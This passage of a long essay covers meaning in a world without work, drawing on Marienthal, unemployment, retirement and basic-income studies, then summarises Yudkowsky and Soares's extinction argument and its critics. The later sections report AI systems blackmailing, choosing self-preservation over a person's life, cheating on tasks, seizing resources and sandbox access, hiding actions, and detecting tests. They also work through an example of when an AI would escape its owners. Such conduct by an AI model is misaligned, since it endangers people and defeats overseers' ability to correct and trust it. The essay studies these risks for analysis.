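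Yudkowsky wouldn't be satisfied with Suits's utopia. He writes that playing one great video game after another "does not make a life story", because the episodes have no lasting consequences. He doesn't like the Culture either, the fictional society that inspires Musk, because its superintelligent machines overshadow the human characters. He would rather keep such machines off the humans' playing field, or else change people so that they don't mind being unnecessary, though he is very wary of tampering with minds.

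Keeping the machines out can harm people. If an AI really could raise the father's daughter better than he could, holding it back would give him a purpose but leave her worse off. Holding back an AI that could treat a disease would be worse, because someone would die so that a doctor could feel needed. Yudkowsky's rule is much easier to accept for carpentry or mathematics, where going slowly only delays the house or the proof. He also suggests relying mostly on fixed rules that are the same for everyone, so that no superior mind arranges each person's life.

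These essays are nearly eighteen years old and may not describe what Yudkowsky hopes for now. Still, they make it hard to argue that people who expect catastrophe can't imagine a good future or wouldn't like one. He also warned that imagining a much better world could drain the life out of the present one. He wrote that a true utopia would run short of victims to rescue, and that anyone who wanted to confront a danger to the whole planet should concentrate on "present-day real life".

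## People who already live without paid work

Bostrom and Suits had to imagine people with nothing they need to do. Millions of people already live without paid work because they lost their jobs, retired or have a partner who earns the money. They don't live in a solved world, and most still cook, clean and worry about bills. But their lives give some evidence on questions the philosophers could only guess at, such as whether relationships can give people enough meaning, as Amodei expects.

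### Marienthal

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna. Almost everyone there depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. Marcus writes in *Austria* that Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle an argument about whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary. *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, reports that researchers from Vienna worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families.

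Lazarsfeld (1932), the team's director, explains in *An unemployed village* that his researchers didn't want to appear as reporters, so they learned about people's lives while handing out clothes, running a sewing class and offering medical advice. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), they gathered records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people and time sheets from 80. They also checked what people told them. When villagers disagreed about what children took to school for lunch, the researchers counted the lunches. Parents sent plenty of food just after each relief payment, and the children went hungry just before the next one.

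The men of Marienthal had more free time than ever before and did less with it. Borrowing from the free library fell by half, and people stopped reading newspapers even when they got them for nothing. For *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel watched the main street from a hidden window. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice while walking along it, compared with about one in six of the women. Of the 33 men whose speed they measured, 18 walked at only two miles an hour. One man's time sheet lists waking his sons, fetching wood and going out to the field, followed by the entry "In the meantime midday comes around."

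Jahoda and colleagues classed 70% of the families as resigned, meaning that they kept house and looked after their children but had no plans and hoped for nothing. Another 23% were unbroken and still looking for a way out, while 7% had given up and were either in despair or neglecting their homes. Even the children had lowered their hopes, and the Christmas presents they wanted cost a third as much as those that children in nearby villages asked for. The answer to Bauer's question, at least for this village, was apathy.

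Unlike the men, the women kept their sense of time, though they were just as poor. Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed", because cooking, washing and mending still filled their days. This suggests that having nothing to do harmed the men in addition to the harm done by poverty. Yet the women wanted the factory back too, even though they had once stayed up half the night to do the housework after a shift. Several said they missed more than the money, and one, aged 29, said that a person stuck at home alone "isn't really alive".

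Marriages and families mostly held together, though couples quarrelled more. This is some evidence against the idea that relationships will supply meaning when work is gone, since the men of Marienthal were listless even though they still had their wives, children and friends. But they were also hungry. The average villager lived on one schilling a day, and half of all suppers consisted of coffee and a little bread. About sixty people, probably including many of the most energetic, had emigrated before the researchers arrived, so the village may have looked more resigned than it would have if they had stayed.

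### Lost income or lost routine

Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, later turned its observations into a theory of why unemployment hurts. The intended or "manifest" benefit of a job is pay. Jahoda argued that jobs also have five unintended or "latent" benefits: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a collective purpose beyond one's own aims. A bus driver, for example, has to be up at five, talks to the other drivers at the depot, and has an answer when a stranger asks what he does. He is busy all day, and he helps a town get to work. On Jahoda's account, he suffers after losing the job mainly because he loses these benefits.

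The psychologist David Fryer argued that unemployment harms people mainly because they lose their pay and, with it, control over their future. Someone who can't be sure of next month's rent can't plan a holiday, a course or a move to another city. Muller notes that Fryer also doubted that people get the latent benefits mainly from paid work. If Fryer is right, a generous universal income should prevent most of the harm from losing work to AI, whereas Jahoda's view implies that people could receive Musk's universal high income and still end up like the men of Marienthal.

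The evidence from Marienthal fits both theories. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, resigned families had 30, families in despair 25, and apathetic families 19. Poverty could explain the difference, as Fryer's theory holds, but so could time without work, because relief payments shrank the longer a person was unemployed and the poorest families had probably been unemployed the longest. Jahoda's theory also relied on what people said about their old jobs after losing them, and Hoare and Machin point out that people may remember a lost job too fondly.

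In *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, Creed and Macintyre (2001) compared the two explanations by asking 248 unemployed Australians about their money worries, their access to each latent benefit, and their wellbeing. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best, but the latent benefits also predicted it, especially status, followed by time structure and collective purpose. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether money worries made people unhappy or unhappy people worried more about money.

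Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, pooled 90 sources covering 69,723 people and also found support for both theories. Money and all the latent benefits except regular activity together accounted for the extra distress of people without jobs. Only money, status and collective purpose helped explain why unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives, and only in part. So replacing a lost wage should help a lot, but it would probably leave a person short of status and collective purpose.

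From 2020 to 2024, ninety years after the factory closed, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) matched 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose half to start four months before the rest. Those who had started work reported much more time structure, activity, social contact, recognition and collective purpose than those still waiting. Their physical health changed little if at all. In later surveys that compared participants with jobless people in similar towns, most of the gains had lasted.

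The experiment can't settle the argument between Jahoda and Fryer, because participants' incomes rose as well. But it bears on whether a job can give people a purpose if it exists mainly for their benefit. The organisers designed the jobs around each participant's needs, and everyone who was offered one after the preparatory training took it. The participants evidently didn't find the work pointless. However, most of them did projects for the municipality, and no robot was available to do those projects better.

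### Losing a job

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of people who live without paid work. All four researchers work at Google DeepMind. They chose studies by their own judgement, not by a fixed procedure, but gave priority to those that can separate cause from correlation.

Unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives and harms their mental health, and the harm grows the longer they are out of work. For some people it may continue for years after they find another job, though studies disagree about this. Yet unemployed people's average mood over the day is about the same as workers'. They enjoy many of their activities less than workers do, but they spend less time on things people dislike, such as working. Someone can therefore have fairly pleasant days and still think their life is going badly, which is a reason not to judge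 a world without work only by how cheerful people are.

Job loss can also shorten people's lives. Comparing workers with the unemployed doesn't prove this, since illness or drinking can also lead to job loss. Studying plant closures avoids much of this problem because everyone loses their job at once, whatever their health. *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Browning and Heinesen, 2012) followed Danish men with steady work histories. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the results, mortality was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher twenty years later. If 10 out of 5,000 such men would normally die in a year, about 18 would die in the year their plant closed.

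These figures don't seem peculiar to Denmark. Sullivan (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, found death rates 50–100% higher than expected in the year after long-serving Pennsylvanian men lost their jobs, and 10–15% higher after twenty years. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs from Chinese state firms died at about one and a half times the rate of those who didn't over two decades.

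Denmark has a generous welfare state, so destitution is unlikely to explain all of the deaths there. But welfare matters a good deal for mental health. In another study that Chan and colleagues cite, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, presumably because Europeans needed them less.

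### Winning the lottery and retiring

People who could afford to stop working often don't. Across several American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working. The Swedish results are weak evidence that people love work, since the average prize was just under $400,000 in today's money, or about $13,000 a year over thirty years before interest. One of the American studies is more convincing because the average prize was $7.2 million, and even those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

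Many of the Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Those who saw work as central to who they were, or who already found their jobs rewarding, were the most likely to stay. This suggests that many people want to work, but less and on their own terms, which is closer to Keynes's fifteen-hour week than to a life of pure leisure. But some of a job's appeal may come from everyone else having one, since a winner who quits at 40 will find that most friends are at work during the day.

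Retirement looks much better than unemployment. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing barely changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and steadily improved for about 5%, often people leaving stressful jobs. But the study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, and those who died sooner may well have been less happy.

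Researchers have used differences in countries' pension ages to show that retiring early worsens people's memory and thinking. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, but it often rises among people who had low status or hard physical jobs over which they had little control.

### Why the same free time suits some people and not others

A retired man of 66 is likely to be happier than an unemployed man of 58, even if they spend their days in much the same way. Chan and colleagues give three reasons: the retired man probably chose to stop working, he has other sources of the latent benefits of work, and nobody expects him to have a job.

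Whether people choose to live without paid work seems to matter a great deal to their wellbeing. Between 20% and 30% of retired people feel that bad health, a layoff or a relative who needed care forced them to stop, and their wellbeing falls much as it does for unemployed people. The difference between them and people who chose to retire remains when researchers take health and income into account. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than any other group, including those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

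People can also choose an arrangement freely and later get stuck in it. Women with their own income can more easily leave an unhappy marriage, and their income doesn't make divorce more likely if they are content. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45%, compared with 21% for men, partly because many women gave up years of paid work to bring up children. A wife who was happy to depend on her husband at 35 may have few options at 55. People who live on a payment from the state or from the owners of AI could be in a similar position if the payer decides to stop.

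Volunteering has the strongest evidence of any substitute for a job. Older people who volunteer tend to have better health, more satisfaction with life and more sense of purpose. In some studies an hour a week is enough, and more than two hours adds little. Healthy and sociable people find it easier to volunteer, so some of this difference probably existed before they started. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* describes a Japanese government survey in which people's sense of *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, depended much more on volunteering and community life than on income. Spending a little time caring for grandchildren also helps, but grandparents who do most of the childcare often become stressed.

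Another substitute is a government job. In 2001 most Gulf countries employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These jobs paid well and were often undemanding. Public employees in Arab countries say they are happier than private employees, and many young people would rather wait unemployed for a government post than take a private job. This shows that a secure, well-paid and easy job is pleasant, but it is weak evidence about what having no job is like. Foreign workers also do most of the hard labour in the Gulf, so a citizen with an easy job still has higher status than most people around him.

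The Gulf also illustrates the risk of dependence. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many expected more pay than private employers offered. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed people who objected.

Jobless people who reach retirement age offer striking evidence about other people's expectations. In a German study, their satisfaction with life rose considerably once they counted as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people passed the early retirement age. Lost routine or income do not easily explain these findings. New pensioners no longer have to feel that they ought to be working. They also no longer have to apply for jobs or fear that an official will stop their benefits, which may explain part of the improvement.

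A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, household or region is also out of work, even though a new job is then harder to find. Jahoda and colleagues had guessed as much in Marienthal. They thought that families would fall into despair at a higher income than in the village if only some people lost their jobs. But the rise in deaths after plant closures is larger where local unemployment is high.

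### Giving people money

Chan and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income would fall well short of replacing what work provides. They infer this from what happens to other groups, because they left out trials of such payments on the grounds that most participants still have jobs or need them. The trials are worth considering alongside their conclusion.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions, which raised their household incomes by about 40% on average. It gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison and assigned everyone to the two groups at random. Its researchers reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients used the time mainly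 for leisure. In the first year they were less stressed and in better mental health than the comparison group, but this difference had disappeared by the second year.

In a smaller German trial, whose results were reported in 2025, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, but were more satisfied with their lives. The two trials therefore had conflicting results on whether the money makes a lasting difference to wellbeing. The American result comes from a much larger sample, but its first year fell in the middle of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have been an unusual relief.

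Neither trial is strong evidence about the effects of a permanent high income. It would be unwise to give up a career for a payment that stops after three years, and $12,000 a year isn't enough to live on in most of the United States. The trials do make it unlikely that people want to stop working as soon as they get the chance. They also suggest that people don't automatically find a new purpose when they get money. Recipients in the American trial didn't get noticeably better jobs, and most didn't go back to school.

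### Courtiers, society ladies and the West End

Most of the people in these studies grew up expecting to have a job. *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier's 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, looks at three groups whose members didn't get their identity from a job. She thinks people without work would probably build their lives, including any jobs in what Imas calls the relational sector, around relationships. She fears this because in her examples such lives are narrow and people spend much of their time guarding their place in the group.

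The courtiers of Louis XIV at Versailles had wealth, leisure and some of the best theatre in Europe, but they went to the theatre mainly to see who else was there. Collier relies mainly on the memoirs of the duke of Saint-Simon, which are full of disputes about rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Collier says the famous Paris salons weren't much better, since the historian Antoine Lilti found that the guests talked mostly about each other and only occasionally about philosophy.

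The second group is upper-class women in a Midwestern American city, whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander described in 1984. Only one had a job. The rest hosted dinners, steered their children towards suitable marriages and, above all, raised money for the opera, hospitals and charities. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it. Few worried about whether it achieved anything, and one admitted, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Collier thinks these women show the idle rich at their best, and that their lives were small but not bad.

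The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. They had jobs but thought little about them, and spent their evenings talking with the same relatives and childhood friends. Gans liked them and admired how close they were. But they distrusted outsiders, and a boy who did too well at school or wanted an office job might be bullied mercilessly. They also distrusted anyone who tried to lead, so they never organised effectively against the city's plan to demolish their neighbourhood, and the city went ahead.

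Collier's explanation is that when people get their dignity from belonging to a group, whatever one member does reflects on all the others, so they watch each other closely and are careful about whom they let in. A job lets people earn respect from strangers for something they do. A waitress can be proud of her skill whoever her parents are. In the life stories that government writers collected from thousands of elderly Americans in the 1930s, work was as important as family and community, even though few of the speakers saw their work as a calling. They were proud of doing a job well and of having bosses and colleagues who noticed.

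The explanation is plausible, but the cases are weak evidence for it because of how Collier chose them. A court of hereditary nobles, a group of women from the same exclusive clubs and a neighbourhood of one ethnic group were bound to turn out exclusive. Each group also had other reasons to behave as it did. The courtiers competed for land and posts that only the king could grant. The society women were protecting privileges that most people in their city lacked. Gans thought the West Enders distrusted outsiders mainly because they were poor and their bosses and politicians actually exploited them, and he saw this distrust fading as conditions improved.

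Collier acknowledges that a world without work needn't look like Versailles, and that West Enders who wanted office jobs and suburban houses had already left by the time Gans arrived. Those who stayed were presumably the ones who minded conformity least. But she leaves out retired people, by far the largest group who rely on relationships instead of jobs. If not having a job makes people clannish, they should become more clannish after they retire. This is worth testing, though people who spent forty years among colleagues may keep the habits they learned at work.

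Evidence from Marienthal gives her view some support. Lazarsfeld reports that as political debate died out in the village, people denounced one another to the authorities more often each year. They may still have needed something to fight about, and had only their neighbours left to fight with. Poverty could also explain this, because people on a tiny income may resent a neighbour who seems to be getting more than a fair share.

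Collier also draws on Adam Smith, who thought markets had made real friendship possible. When people depended on relatives and patrons to survive, every relationship was partly a transaction, but someone who earns a wage from strangers can choose friends out of sympathy. Smith's argument is about not depending on friends for money, and an income paid to everyone as a right would protect that independence at least as well as a wage. But people would lose that independence if they needed the right connections to get a relational job. People would still need respect, but they can also earn that outside work, for example in a chess club that ranks members by how well they play rather than by family background.

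### What could carry over to a world without work

The shame of unemployment would probably disappear in a society where nobody had a job. It depends on the belief that a healthy adult ought to be working, and it seems to lift when a person reaches retirement age or the neighbours are out of work too. But if AI takes some jobs long before others, the people who lose theirs first will live among others who still work and still judge them. The evidence on today's unemployed would apply to them almost unchanged, including at least some of the extra deaths.

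The effects of an empty day are more likely to carry over. The idleness of the men on Marienthal's main street didn't come from their neighbours' disapproval, since most of their neighbours were idle too. A richer village would have had more to do, and some of the men might have taken up golf or gone back to the theatre club. But someone who can do a thing just as well next month may never do it, however much money they have. The damage early retirement does to memory also seems likely to carry over, unless people find something else that makes them think hard.

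Lottery winners are a poor guide to a world without work. They kept their jobs, alongside colleagues who needed the work, and nobody could do that if no employer wanted a human. Retired people are a better guide because they show that people can live contentedly for decades without being economically necessary, but they had a working life first. No study here follows people who never worked, never expected to and had no working parents to copy. The Midwestern ladies come closest, but their husbands had jobs.

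How the findings about choice would apply is also unclear. In a sense, nobody in a world without jobs would have chosen to stop working, so everyone might resemble the people who felt forced to retire. But someone who grows up not expecting to have a job has nothing taken away, and may resent the lack of one no more than people today resent not hunting for their food. The first generation would probably find it hardest, because they would have trained for careers and built their plans around them.

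Housework may be the closest precedent for machines taking over work that gave a large group of people their role. Stevenson describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the need for a housewife's skill. At first women didn't gain much free time, because people began to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. But the work had come to seem less necessary, and many women felt a lack of purpose that the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963.

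These women usually had husbands, children, friends and enough money, but many still wanted something more. Keynes had noticed something similar in 1930. Many eventually found other roles outside the home, in education, public life and especially paid work. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to about 60% by the end of the century. If machines can do the paid work too, people will have to find purpose without taking jobs.

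## Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that if a company or government builds superintelligence soon, everyone will die, leaving nobody to look for a purpose outside work. This claim gives their book its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Yudkowsky, who also wrote the Fun Theory essays, founded it in 2000 to build a superintelligence himself, according to Collier's *More Was Possible*, and later turned it into a group that studies the dangers. Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president.

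### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence with methods much like today's. From there, the argument has four steps:

1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they can't read the numbers and tell how it will behave.
2. Training doesn't fix what a system ends up wanting. It rewards good behaviour, and many different sets of goals lead to the same good behaviour during training.
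3. Whatever the system wants, it will almost always do better with more resources and worse if people shut it down. This is instrumental convergence, and it gives a superintelligence reasons to take what people need and to stop them from interfering.
4. Humans would lose the resulting conflict.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's sense of the word, an AI can "want" something without having feelings. Their book's example, which Kraus (2025) describes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pieces, sets traps and wins. They say it wants to win, which is a fair description of how it plays.

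Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that they expect AI to kill everyone "with high probability" if the world stays on its current trajectory. On their view, extinction is therefore the default outcome of the present course, which includes all the alignment work AI companies already do. Amodei uses "default" in the same sense, but for the opposite outcome.

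But Soares doesn't think extinction is inevitable. In October 2026 he put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Suppose he means 60%, and that a superintelligence, once built, has a 97% chance of killing everyone. (In his *Book Review* of the book, Scott Alexander guesses that MIRI puts this danger at 95–99%.) Then he must think there is about a 62% chance that someone builds it within the decade. On figures like these, nearly all the chance of survival comes from nobody building it (38 of the 40 percentage points) rather than from building it and living (2 points).

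The argument depends most on the claim about training, and Alexander notes that Yudkowsky and Soares work hardest to defend it. Few people dispute that engineers grow AI. An AI that gathers resources is dangerous mainly if it doesn't care about people, and who would win a conflict matters only if the AI has a reason to start one. To show that extinction is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that people couldn't correct an AI's bad goals in time.

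### Growing an AI

Training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights. The system produces an answer, an automatic process adjusts each weight slightly to improve that answer, and the cycle repeats billions of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares the process to watering a plant without understanding photosynthesis. Researchers can now interpret some of what goes on inside a model, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that seeing a problem doesn't mean you can fix it.

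All this is true, but it may not add much to the argument. Collier points out that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have dangerous goals in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand, because he thought its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If so, it hardly matters how people make the first version. She also thinks that growing AI may help, because today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values. Human writing also depicts plenty of lying and murder, but a system that learned from it is probably less strange than one that learned from nothing human.

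### What training leaves open

The book's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, which left humans with a liking for sweet things. For most of history, sweet food was also rich in energy. Then people invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. In the same way, an AI that learned to win users' approval might discover, once it had more power, that drugging them wins more approval than helping them.

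Such goals are hard to tell apart in training because they can lead to the same behavior. A shop assistant who values honesty and one who fears the camera above the till will both give the right change, so the manager can't tell which is which until the camera breaks.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison with evolution. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome. They argue that evolution could act only on the genome, which holds very little of what a brain contains and nothing that a person learns, whereas training acts directly on every weight. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel, since someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too.

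That example is less comforting than it looks, because medieval Europe condemned such lending but its merchants devised contracts that disguised the interest. They wanted the money, though they had learned what their neighbours disapproved of. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that evolution is a poor guide to how well deliberate training can work. Kraus adds that no engineer watched over evolution, whereas developers can pause training, try clever tests and change the method.

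In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the argument doesn't depend on the analogy to evolution. He argues that training AIs for success produces a mess of drives that happen to balance out in training. He says today's models already look like this, and that developers patch the symptoms without finding the causes. His example is a model whose carefully built restrictions fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

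The book's supplement offers evidence from real models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, and in an invented scenario, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT flattered its users absurdly, and some chatbots encouraged people's delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and thoroughly human. This is a good reply to the claim that AI has alien drives, but it does little to show that AI is safe, since a superintelligence that admired Hitler would also be a catastrophe. More importantly, if models pick up human faults from human writing, they may also pick up some human kindness, and the book's claim that their preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours looks too strong.

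Barnett and colleagues also object that no evidence could count against the theory. They say Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a model's friendly behavior to training and say they expected any hostile behavior. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues write, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be a poisoner.

It can be consistent to learn more from an AI's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour. Suppose an AI with bad goals behaves well in 99% of conversations and one with good goals in 99.9%. A friendly conversation then tells us almost nothing, but the AI with bad goals is ten times as likely to produce a hostile one. A million friendly conversations would normally show that an AI has good goals, but not if it behaved well in all of them for the same reason, such as knowing that it couldn't get away with behaving badly.

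### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012) set out the two ideas behind the third step. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

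Suppose an AI values finishing a project at 100 and cares about nothing else. There is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off first, so obedience is worth 90 to it on average. It could also try to copy itself to a computer its owners don't control. If it succeeds, it will certainly finish the project, but if they catch it, they will switch it off for good. The AI will stay if the chance of getting caught is 50%, because escaping is then worth only 50, but it will try to escape if the chance falls to 5%, because escaping is then worth 95.

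The AI doesn't value survival for its own sake and bears its owners no ill will. Only its skill changed between the two cases. Its goal stayed the same, so its record of obedience gave no indication of what it would do later.

Resources matter for similar reasons. A second data centre makes the AI's project more likely to succeed, and so does stopping anyone from building a rival AI. People could die simply because they were in the way, much as people destroy orangutans' forests for the land.

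Not every goal has this effect. An AI that wanted only to finish one report by Friday would have little use for a second data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with goals that more resources can always advance a little further. Amodei objects that such arguments assume an AI with a single narrow obsession, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect one with perhaps millions of odd preferences. If even a few of those preferences can never be fully satisfied, the AI has a reason to keep acquiring resources.

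An AI might also have scruples. Many people who want to be richer wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it. The AI in the example has no such scruples because it cares only about the project. Whether real systems have them depends on the values they acquire in training, so the third step can't establish much without the second.

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that a risk-averse AI might prefer a deal with humans to a dangerous grab for power. Bensinger replies that grabbing power can be the safer choice. For example, if obedience carries a 10% risk of losing everything, even a cautious AI would escape once escaping carried a lower risk. Bensinger also doesn't expect the AI to keep its promises after that point.

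The best real-world evidence for this step is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, and many tried to hide what they had done. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI agents that worked together that summer to cheat on tasks, gain resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality. Some sacrificed themselves, which suggests that survival was not their main aim. The agents weren't trying to kill anyone and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm, but it is now hard to maintain that AI systems seek resources only in theory.

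### Whether humans would lose

Soares compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure that Carlsen would win, but he doesn't know which piece would give checkmate. In *One Extinction Scenario*, he and Yudkowsky explain that the takeover story in their book is not a prediction, because the outcome is easier to foresee than the path to it. They think even an AI with the mind of a moderate genius could win. Computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire, and an AI can copy itself in minutes, while a human takes about twenty years to grow up.

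We can be confident that Carlsen would win a chess game because he has beaten many people under fixed rules, but nobody has seen a superintelligence fight a civilisation. Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies could guard their models better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read everything a stronger one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't be able to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate and leave humans out.

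Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, makes a physicist's objection that the world has friction that a chessboard lacks. A civilisation of machines needs an enormous amount of material, which takes a long time to move around the globe, and preparing a worldwide attack without anyone noticing would be very hard.

These obstacles are serious for an AI that has to build everything in secret. They matter much less if people build the infrastructure for it, and Alexander expects investors to compete to supply automated factories. If a true superintelligence already ran the mines, the robots and the power stations, it would not need secrecy, and it is hard to see how people could defeat it. They would have a much better chance against the first AI that was somewhat cleverer than they are, if the economy still ran on human labour.

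### Only one try

The book calls the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty of alignment. Engineers can test an AI and learn from their mistakes before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but after that point a single mistake could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and often can't repair after launch.

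Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, yet it can't take over the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time in a similar position, during which people can notice and fix problems. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through many small corrections, without anyone finding a general solution to alignment. Collier similarly argues that the book's certainty depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs such a jump.

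Bensinger supports him with the example of a ruler who gives a general one more soldier each day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's earlier loyalty is a poor guide to what he will do then. Similarly, even if the chance of catching the AI considering escape fell by only a tenth of a percentage point a month, there would still be a month in which it switched from obeying to leaving.

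But generals also misjudge their strength. A ruler with a hundred ambitious generals will probably see a few of them move too early and fail. If an AI estimates a 5% chance of getting caught when the real figure is 50%, it will be caught half the time. The more slowly AI improves, the more such failures people should see before an attempt succeeds. The attack on Hugging Face may have been one of these failures. Slow progress therefore helps if people respond to them.

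In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will respond to warning shots. They expect each escape attempt to be only slightly bolder than the last, so each will seem like old news until one succeeds. Kraus thinks they underestimate people. The AI in the book's story can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. Real companies do at least some testing, and in September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model because of the results.

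MacAskill mainly hopes that AI will help with alignment. People would align a system slightly weaker than a human expert, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. Bensinger expects almost nothing from this if companies keep racing. He argues that an AI weak enough to trust will be either as stumped as its makers or confidently wrong, while one clever enough to solve the problem may not want to. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that applying lessons from weaker minds to stronger ones requires an untested theory of how minds change as they grow.

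MIRI claims that present work is insufficient, not that it is useless. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. His argument is stronger, because the difficulties Bensinger describes are real but show only that alignment might fail, not that it almost certainly will.

### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. This counts against the idea that each new model will be easier to control than the last, and against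 the idea that companies will release anything that sells.

Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes one of the tests. Researchers put models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and deliberately left it insecure. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

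That large improvement is what Barnett and colleagues would expect from repeated correction. But the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that when it tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The model may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, but these results can't establish that, just as the manager can't tell how a shop assistant behaves unwatched if the assistant knows where the camera is.

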